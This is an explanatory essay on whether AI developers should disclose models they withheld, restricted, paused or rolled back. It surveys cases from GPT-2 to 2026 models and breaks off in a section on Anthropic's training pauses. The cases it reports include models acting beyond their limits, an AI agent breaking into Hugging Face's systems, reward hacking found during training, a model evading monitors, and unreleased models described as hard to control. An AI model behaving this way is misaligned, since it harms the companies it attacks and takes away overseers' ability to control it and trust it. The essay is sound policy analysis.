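# Should AI developers publicly disclose models they decided not to deploy?

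## What it means not to deploy a model, and what it means to disclose that

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in most cases sell access to them. The public usually first hears of a model on the day it goes on sale. But developers also train models that they never sell, offer some only to a few chosen customers, delay others for months, and occasionally stop training a model partway. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described an unreleased "Model 2" in one of its periodic risk reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, it appeared to be stronger than anything the company offered to customers, and the company had no plans to release it.

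People who work on AI governance disagree about whether developers should tell the public about decisions like this one, partly because the terms are loose. A "decision not to deploy" can mean anything from shelving a finished model to pausing a training run for a week, and "disclosing" it can mean a press release or a confidential letter to a regulator.

### From training to general release

In pre-training, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through a network and adjusts the network until it predicts text well. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Along the way, engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given moment. They also keep variants, such as a "helpful-only" version,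 without safeguards, for testers to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes both snapshots and variants. For most of its early development, then, "the model" is a set of related files, and it can be hard to say which of them a decision is about.

Testing runs alongside training and intensifies towards the end. Company staff, and sometimes outside groups or government bodies, measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Employees then start using the model for real work, which is called internal deployment. After that, the developer may give it to selected outside users (a restricted release) or to any customer or member of the public who accepts the terms (a general release). These stages overlap. Staff often work with an early snapshot while training continues, and a few partners can have access to a model while employees are using it heavily.

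A developer can decide not to proceed at any of these points. It can stop pre-training, pause reinforcement learning, or go back to an earlier snapshot. It can also keep a model from its own employees. Before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review. A developer can also limit a model to staff or partners, or withdraw one that is already on sale.

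Decisions made earlier in a model's development matter more than they used to. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This second rule became a practical concern in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

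### Two definitions of internal deployment

Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other stage, and researchers do not agree on where it begins and ends. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and they expect that some advanced systems will only ever be used that way. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also require exclusivity, but they specify when internal deployment starts. They count a tool that engineers are still building as in development, and as internally deployed once it is doing useful work.

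In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers can also use it. These are tasks that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure: AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, and maintaining the systems that train and serve them. They call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models".

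Suppose thousands of employees use a model to write training code, and one outside partner then gets access. If internal deployment requires exclusivity, the model no longer counts as internally deployed, even though the employees use it as before. Charnock and colleagues would still count it. Their definition excludes a finished model that sits unused on a server, but they still consider that case because the model could be stolen.

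Here, "internal deployment" means that a company uses a model for its own work, and a "withheld model" is one that the company has kept from general release. Model 2 is both internally deployed and withheld. A chatbot that is sold to the public and also writes its developer's code is internally deployed but not withheld.

### Kinds of decision, and the reasons behind them

| Decision | What the developer does | What outsiders can notice unaided |
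|---|---|---|
| Withholding for good | Finishes a model and never makes it generally available | Usually nothing |
| Restricted release | Gives the model only to selected outside users | A partner programme, if the partners are free to talk |
| Staged release | Widens access, or releases larger versions, step by step | Each step as it happens |
| Delay | Puts off a release that it still intends | A missed date, if it had announced one |
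| Training pause | Halts some or all of a model's training for a time | Usually nothing |
| Partial rollback | Throws away some training and resumes from an earlier snapshot | Usually nothing |
| Abandonment | Ends a project before it has a finished model | Rumours at most |

Decisions to withhold a model or pause training are not always final or complete. Nobody can be sure that a model is withheld for good until it is obsolete, and Anthropic's statement that it did "not currently have plans" to release Model 2 allows for a later release. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused only the higher-risk part of its reinforcement learning, for several weeks, and had since resumed most of it. A developer can also make two deployment decisions about the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single new model in two configurations, one for general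 use with extra safeguards and one with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners.

A company may decide not to deploy a model because it is dangerous or not good enough, or because it would cost more to run than customers will pay. A law or an official order may also prevent deployment. Or the company may prefer to wait, perhaps because a better version is a month away.

These reasons are hard to separate because a remedy for one problem tends to create another. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), before Anthropic launched the general-use version of its June model, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards and set those safeguards so cautiously that they also blocked many harmless requests. A developer that faced the same trade-off and shelved the model instead could truthfully say that the model was too dangerous without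 the safeguards, not good enough with them, or too expensive to safeguard, and it would probably give whichever reason sounded best.

Model 2 shows how little an outsider can conclude about why a model was not released. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that this was one of them. The blogger thezvi, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it also plausible that the model was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up Anthropic's rivals. All of these could be true together. A company's written policy does not settle the question either. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking abilities, but a footnote in the system card makes clear that the company's safety policy did not require this. A disclosure rule that covered only decisions required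 by such policies would not have applied to Mythos Preview.

### Four questions about disclosure

A developer can disclose that a model exists, what it can do, why it was held back, and the evidence for that reason. Anthropic fully disclosed Model 2's existence but only part of the rest. According to figures reported in thezvi's commentary, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, but gained only 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, perhaps a month of normal progress. Anthropic gave its reason for holding the model back in a sentence or two to a news site. As for the evidence, it warned that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

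Disclosures also differ in their audience, which may be the public, a regulator, an outside evaluator, or rivals. A company cannot tell the public without telling its rivals, but it can tell a regulator or an evaluator in confidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report containing five passages that the public version lacks, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

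The third question is when the decision is disclosed. The disclosure lag, the time between a decision and its publication, can be as short as an hour or indefinite. The fourth question is whose choice the disclosure was. A company may volunteer the information, a law may compel it, an employee may leak it, or customers may notice that something is gone.

With four kinds of content and four audiences, a developer has sixteen choices about what to disclose to whom, though not all are independent, and must also decide when to make each disclosure. Two people can therefore both favour "disclosure" and want quite different things. Charnock and colleagues, for example, propose a high-level public report, with the sensitive detail going only to regulators and trusted evaluators, and some facts released to the public after a short delay. Someone who worries about helping competitors could accept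 most of this proposal.

Developers already publish three kinds of document relevant to these questions. One is the system card, a report on one model's abilities, tests and risks. Developers usually publish it when they release the model, so a model that is never released usually wouldn't get one. The card for Mythos Preview was the first that Anthropic published without a general release.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which safeguards a model needs, given its abilities. The levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards are called capability thresholds. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, the fifth that year. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the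 policy doesn't require it.

A risk report covers the danger from all of a developer's models together. Anthropic has committed to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has launched anything, and to include internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has covered before. It disclosed Model 2 in one of these reports. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication.

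### Hard cases

A training run produces many snapshots, and engineers discard most of them because a later one is better. This should not count as a decision not to deploy, because nobody considered releasing those snapshots. But if engineers return to an earlier snapshot because they saw alarming behaviour, they have changed course over a risk. That counts as a partial rollback, even though neither version would have reached customers.

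A research prototype that was never meant as a product does not count either, so long as it stays an experiment. But outsiders cannot check a developer's intentions, and the developer can revise them. Anthropic described Model 2 in roughly these terms while its employees were using it for coding, long multi-step tasks and generating data. A model that thousands of staff rely on but no customer can buy is no longer an experiment, whatever the original plan was, and should count.

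A model that forty partner organisations can use is a restricted release, which also counts, regardless of the number of partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations in early June 2026. This was still a restricted release because Anthropic chose which organisations had access.

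The hardest case began a few days later, when Anthropic released its new model on 9 June in the two configurations described above, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control powers that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. The company announced the directive that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

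The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the group as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

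This was only partly a decision not to deploy. The government banned foreign users, and Anthropic, with little room to do otherwise, extended the ban to everyone. It was also a withdrawal, because the public had been using Fable 5 for three days. The case belongs in any record of why a model was unavailable, but it is poor evidence on whether developers volunteer such information, because customers would have noticed within minutes that the model was gone.

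The reason for the recall came out much more slowly than news of the recall itself. The letter gave no specifics, and at first Anthropic could say only that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Eighteen days later it added that the finding came from researchers at Amazon. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models on the market could find the same software flaws, and the company had objected from the start that such a narrow finding did not justify a recall. According to Bove, the administration worried that hostile actors could get past the safeguards.

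In the same period, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. The reason for the limit matters because, to an outsider who did not know of the request, the limit would have looked like an ordinary commercial choice.

### Where a reporting rule could draw the line

Any duty to report undeployed models must distinguish a decision not to deploy from the routine discarding of experiments. If every dropped experiment counted, developers would file hundreds of trivial entries and readers would miss the few that mattered. But a developer could avoid a duty that covered only cancelled products by never calling anything a product.

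A model's use and risk are better tests than the developer's intentions, because an auditor could examine evidence of both. Anthropic's policy already works somewhat like this. Its risk reports must at least cover any model it deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whether or not it ever planned to sell the model. The policy's weakness is that Anthropic itself decides, beyond this minimum, whether a model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models.

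It can also be hard to date a decision not to deploy. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand, so there may be no single day on which a developer makes that decision. Charnock and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. Regular reports work well enough for models in steady use, but less well for pauses and rollbacks, which can begin and end between two reports. For those, it makes more sense to require a report whenever a developer stops or reverses training because of something it has learned about the risk.

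## Models that were withheld or released in stages

Few decisions not to deploy a model are public in any detail, and the earliest well-known one dates from 2019. The cases differ in what the developer withheld, the reason it gave, how soon it told anyone, and what it eventually did with the model.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no product to sell, published a paper about a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the model, said that the company would release only a much smaller version and would also withhold the training data and training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce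 "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news articles, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped only that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field some time to discuss the consequences. It said it was unsure the decision was right and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again after six months, which it did.

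OpenAI then released the model in stages, in four sizes measured by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller versions.) From May it also shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security, and it published sample outputs from all four sizes so that researchers could practise recognising text from a model they did not have. By August four research organisations were studying the unreleased model for OpenAI. Cornell University, for example, studied whether readers believed its output, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it.

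Research on GPT-2 gave OpenAI reasons both for caution and for release. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times, and that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing models. In November it reported credibility scores, out of ten, of 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the one below it, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Researchers at Middlebury had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

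It is hard to learn much from the lack of observed misuse during GPT-2's staged release. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, so OpenAI was mainly watching for misuse of models it already considered less dangerous. One would expect little misuse if GPT-2 was harmless, but also if the delay had worked. The delay was also becoming less useful, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

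Opinion at the time was split. The EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had adopted a staged release for its own text generator, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need precedents for handling dangerous research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. GPT-2's release was a fairly good precedent, because outsiders knew what OpenAI was withholding, why, and roughly when it would reconsider. They have known less about most models withheld since.

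A staged release works only as long as the developer controls the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The company first offered the model as a hosted service and intended to release its weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Weights are the files that let anyone run a model on their own computer.

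### The first Claude, and two voice models

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It described this decision the following March, in two sentences partway through a long essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). By then, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

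OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic mentioned Claude while explaining that it did not want to speed up AI progress and was therefore careful about demonstrating advanced abilities, even when it did not publish its methods. A developer with this worry has a reason to keep a model secret as well as to withhold it, because announcing that it has the best model would also encourage rivals.

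Some outsiders knew about Claude before its commercial release. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, selected safety researchers had access from 2022. Everyone else waited about a year for disclosure. Anthropic's two-sentence explanation came after the decision was over and gave no figures for the gap that supposedly justified the wait, so readers had to take Anthropic's word that the gap existed.

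Developers of voice-cloning systems worried about a more concrete harm, fraud. In June 2023 Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox but did not release the model or its code, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and limited it to a small group of partners. A year later it was still in limited preview. Both companies gave their reasons when they announced the models. They had little to lose by doing so, because other firms were already selling voice cloning and competitors would learn nothing surprising. For the same reason, withholding the two models did not keep voice cloning from fraudsters, although it may have kept better versions from them.

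### Claude Mythos Preview

For seven years, GPT-2 was the standard example of a language model that a company considered too dangerous to release. Then, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available.

Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks by then. During training it had shown signs of unusually strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that such a model might damage the company's own systems. Employees could use earlier models as soon as a snapshot passed routine checks. This time Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small group of testers for 24 hours. During that period, specialists in alignment (whether a model's goals and behaviour are what its developers intended), interpretability (what happens inside the network) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments.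 They found no evidence of coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's. The research leadership reviewed the findings, and the company opened the model to its staff on 24 February.

Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only once employees were using the model for real work. Early versions acted outside their limits in a few dozen incidents that the company considered significant. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, and judged the final version much improved but not free of the problem. These problems were not why it withheld the model. It kept using Mythos Preview internally throughout, and considered the remaining risk manageable enough to let partners use it too.

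Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview was that, in tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing, a programme whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

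Anthropic published far more about Mythos Preview than it had about the first Claude, including a system card of more than 240 pages. Restricting access prevents many kinds of public misuse, but the company still tested the model to the standard it applies to a full public release, and it included an appendix on how the model behaves in ordinary conversation. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic said it had no plans to offer Mythos Preview itself to everyone but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class. It first had to build safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, which it would test on a less capable model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and the delay reasonable.

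There was less agreement about the footnote on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had not required Anthropic to withhold the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called it alarming that the policy had missed a risk this large, and faulted Anthropic for leaving hacking out of the policy's main categories when it already knew about Mythos. But thezvi was also somewhat reassured that the company had withheld the model anyway. On this view, the written policy matters less than it seems to, because a company with good judgement will act without being told to, and other companies will find a way round the text.

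The policy can also be defended. It targets particular catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons, models that work against their developers, and automated AI research that accelerates out of control. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview against each of these and concluded that the risks were low, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The policy therefore did what it was written to do, and Anthropic handled hacking separately, using ordinary judgement.

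This explains the footnote well enough, but more importantly, it means that the most prominent decision to withhold a model since GPT-2 was discretionary. If Anthropic had been shorter of money or more worried about a rival's launch, it could have sold Mythos Preview in April without breaking its own policy.

### From a withheld model to a withheld ability

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, after a nine-week wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had moved quickly from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

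Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. Its later release, Fable 5, was slightly stronger, but Anthropic withheld some of its capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics in biology, hacking or the development of advanced AI models, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened on about 5% of ordinary requests, and customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. For the remaining requests, the public had a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April.

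Under this arrangement, Fable 5 was initially meant to give deliberately weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it only in the 319-page system card. Users who found the passage were furious. Within 48 hours, the company apologised and promised to make these restrictions as visible as the model's other restrictions.

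Anthropic had a real argument for hiding the restrictions. People can probe a visible restriction and learn to get around it, so it has to be broader and will block more innocent requests. But thezvi pointed out that a hidden restriction makes everyone wonder whether it applies to them, including the great majority it would never affect. The same trade-off applies to whole models. Disclosure can make a safeguard easier to defeat, but people who discover that a company kept a model secret become suspicious of everything else it does.

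Restricted release has since become an ordinary way to sell a powerful model. OpenAI followed Mythos Preview with restricted releases of its own, including GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences. By November 2026, Anthropic was launching its models in pairs. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but security teams must apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic publishes test scores for both models on the page, including Mythos 5.2's score of 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws.

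Companies have an incentive to disclose restricted releases, because customers cannot apply for access to a model they have never heard of. They do not have this incentive when a model has no outside users.

### Models that became known by other routes

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure, but did not identify the agent's developer. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that the agent was its own and that the break-in happened when two of its models acted outside the limits set for them during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described the other only as a more capable "pre-release model".

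Readers would naturally have taken that to mean a product on its way to market. A week later OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal research prototype, "never intended for public release", and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the break-in. By then OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access. Within eight days, the public had learned that the model existed, that it was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had shelved it, but not its name, its age or any test results. OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

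OpenAI might never have mentioned this model if it had stayed inside its test environment. A reporting rule might not have required disclosure either, since a rule that exempts experiments would have exempted this prototype. Yet the prototype affected another company before doing any useful work that OpenAI has described. A prototype that outperforms the company's best named model at hacking is worth reporting even if it has only been used in tests.

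Other unreleased models have become known through their mathematical results. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

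Results like these are an odd form of disclosure because they show the model's most impressive side and little else. A proof is excellent evidence of ability, since anyone with the training can check it, and it sets a minimum for what the model can do. But when a company publishes only a proof, outsiders don't learn how the model behaves, how many employees use it, or why customers can't have it.

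Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that they were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest ones could be released safely at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only.

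OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed training on one recent model for security reasons. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the models exist or that they are much stronger than the public ones.

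The report has an impressive number of sources, but they are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who are not worried. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The report does not name the models or give any test results. Its claim about the models' ability is safer than its claim that they resist control, because the mathematical results independently support the first. The evidence for the second is largely what the sources said, though the Hugging Face incident makes it easier to believe.

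If the sources are right, Anthropic's reply is also the best argument for wanting to know more. A company that withholds a model from customers for safety reasons but keeps using it prevents customers from misusing the model, but does not address the risk that the model itself causes harm from inside the company.

### Delay or refusal, and who did the telling

The table sets these cases beside that of Anthropic's Model 2.

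| Model | What the developer held back, and why | How the public learned of it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Full model, data and training code; fear of deceptive or abusive text | OpenAI announced it at once | Full release after nine months |
| First Claude (2022) | The model; safety research first, and concern about speeding up AI progress | Anthropic explained about a year later | General release in 2023 |
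| Voice Engine (2024) | General access; fear of misuse of cloned voices | OpenAI announced it along with the limits | Still in limited preview a year later |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General access; hacking ability | Anthropic published a system card six weeks after internal use began | Partners only; a public successor with safeguards after nine weeks |
| OpenAI's research prototype (2026) | The model; never meant as a product | OpenAI reported it after Hugging Face announced a break-in | Deactivated |
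| Model 2 (2026) | The model; an exploratory version | Anthropic included it in a periodic risk report | In internal use, with no plans for release |
| Models behind the mathematical results (2026) | The models; no reason reported | Anthropic and OpenAI showed what they had solved | Unreleased in late November |
| Models in Mills's report (2026) | The models; doubts about safety | Employees told a reporter | Unreleased, with their future under debate |

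The last two rows may overlap, since some of the models that worry employees could be the ones that produced the proofs.

In three of these cases, withholding amounted to a delay. The public got GPT-2 after nine months, Claude after about a year, and a successor to Mythos Preview after nine weeks. Only the OpenAI prototype appears to have been withheld permanently, and OpenAI had not planned to release it anyway. The delays for GPT-2 and the first Claude ended because other developers caught up and there was less and less to gain by waiting, not because either company had found its model safer than it had thought. The delay for Mythos Preview ended because Anthropic built safeguards that it considered good enough.

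If the models that are still unreleased follow the pattern of GPT-2, their developers will release them when rivals have something similar, whether or not anyone has solved the problems that Mills's sources describe. If they follow the pattern of Mythos Preview, their release will depend on safeguards against misuse by customers, which would not help much with a model that its own developer cannot control. If the companies decide to keep their best models for themselves, the short delays of the past will be a poor guide to what happens next.

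In most of the cases, the developer was the first to disclose the model and could choose when to do so and how much detail to give. The exceptions are the prototype, which became public because another company had reported a break-in, and the models that employees described to Axios. According to the available accounts, the developers had trouble controlling the models in both exceptions.

How much developers have disclosed about a model has depended more on how widely they shared it than on how dangerous it was. OpenAI wrote at length about GPT-2 while releasing it in stages, and Anthropic wrote more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview while sharing it with partners. But Anthropic wrote only two sentences about the first Claude, and OpenAI wrote only a few lines about its prototype in an incident report.

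## Training runs that were paused, delayed or rolled back

Outsiders are even less likely to notice a training pause than a withheld model. Employees use a withheld model, partners may get access to it, and its developer may eventually want to publicize something it produced. During a pause, customers keep using existing models, and only insiders know that the schedule has slipped. If the company makes up the lost time, even the release date stays the same.

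The best-documented pauses all happened in 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly everything the public knows about them comes from those two companies. Other companies may have paused without disclosing it, and so may these two before 2026.

"We paused training" can describe very different events. A large developer has many runs going at once, so it can stop reinforcement learning on one model while it pre-trains the next, or hold back its biggest run while smaller ones continue. It can halt all training but let employees keep using finished snapshots. It can also give the idle chips to another project, so a two-week pause may delay the next model by two weeks, by more, or not at all. The conditions for restarting also matter. A company that will resume on a fixed date has promised less than one that will resume only after the model passes a test.

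### OpenAI's August slowdown

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July, so it had probably ended before the public heard of it.

The announcement covered three other halts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Immediately after the break-in, the company had stopped using its most capable models for some kinds of research, then allowed that research to resume case by case. Much of the work on Astra, its upcoming model, would stay paused until it met stricter security requirements. The two weeks in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) therefore applied to only one of the four halts. OpenAI did not mention pre-training,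 which may have continued throughout.

The public already knew about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI therefore had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

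OpenAI disclosed this finding within a day, in a post that said it had stopped some work on Astra. The post did not mention the two-week pause in training other models, which was then either under way or had just ended. Readers learned of that pause 11 days later.

They also had to guess at some of the reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities were outstripping safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment (working against its intended goals). Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

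### Why OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It launched the model on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

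OpenAI supported the release mainly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to go beyond its task in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to misbehave.

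These results are good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. They are weaker evidence that Astra was safe enough to release, because it was also much better at hacking, and a more dangerous model has to fail less often to pose the same risk. OpenAI itself judged whether Astra was safe enough, under a framework it was rewriting at the time. But its openness about the monitoring problem makes the rest of its account more believable.

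In the 1 September post OpenAI also reported that it had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI said the runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra. In August it had described only its "largest planned" run, without naming the model.

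### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model acted outside its limits during training. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced a much broader halt than the one in the summer. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools such as a web browser. An OpenAI employee quoted by Kahn wrote that "all inference" had stopped, which would cover every use of the models. Because these accounts differed, outsiders could not be sure what the pause included, even though OpenAI had announced it promptly.

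The conditions for resuming were clearer than in August. OpenAI would resume training only after confirming that it had fixed the weakness in its controls and testing the system further by trying to break it. The company also expected to pause again as other problems came up, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not make this public until 23 October, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Internal use of the models restarted the same day, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The public therefore had reason to think for 28 days that OpenAI's most advanced training was paused, although it had resumed six days after the pause was announced. Anyone relying on the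 pause, such as a legislator deciding how urgent a bill was, would have been wrong for most of that time.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

On 31 August, Anthropic announced a partial pause of several weeks in training on what it calls higher-risk environments. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of practice tasks and a way of scoring them. The company began the pause after finding that its models had acted outside their limits during tests. At the time of the announcement, some environments still needed a manual check before training on them could resume, and others had to wait for an improved safeguard.

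On 14 August, two weeks before this announcement, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Its own partial pause was probably in force that day. The two statements can both be true, since the first was about entire models and the second about some of their training tasks. But Axios was contrasting Anthropic with OpenAI that week, and a reader would not have guessed that both companies had recently paused some of their training.

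The 31 August post also described two earlier events, apparently for the first time in public. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Engineers went back to a snapshot from before the reward hacking began and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

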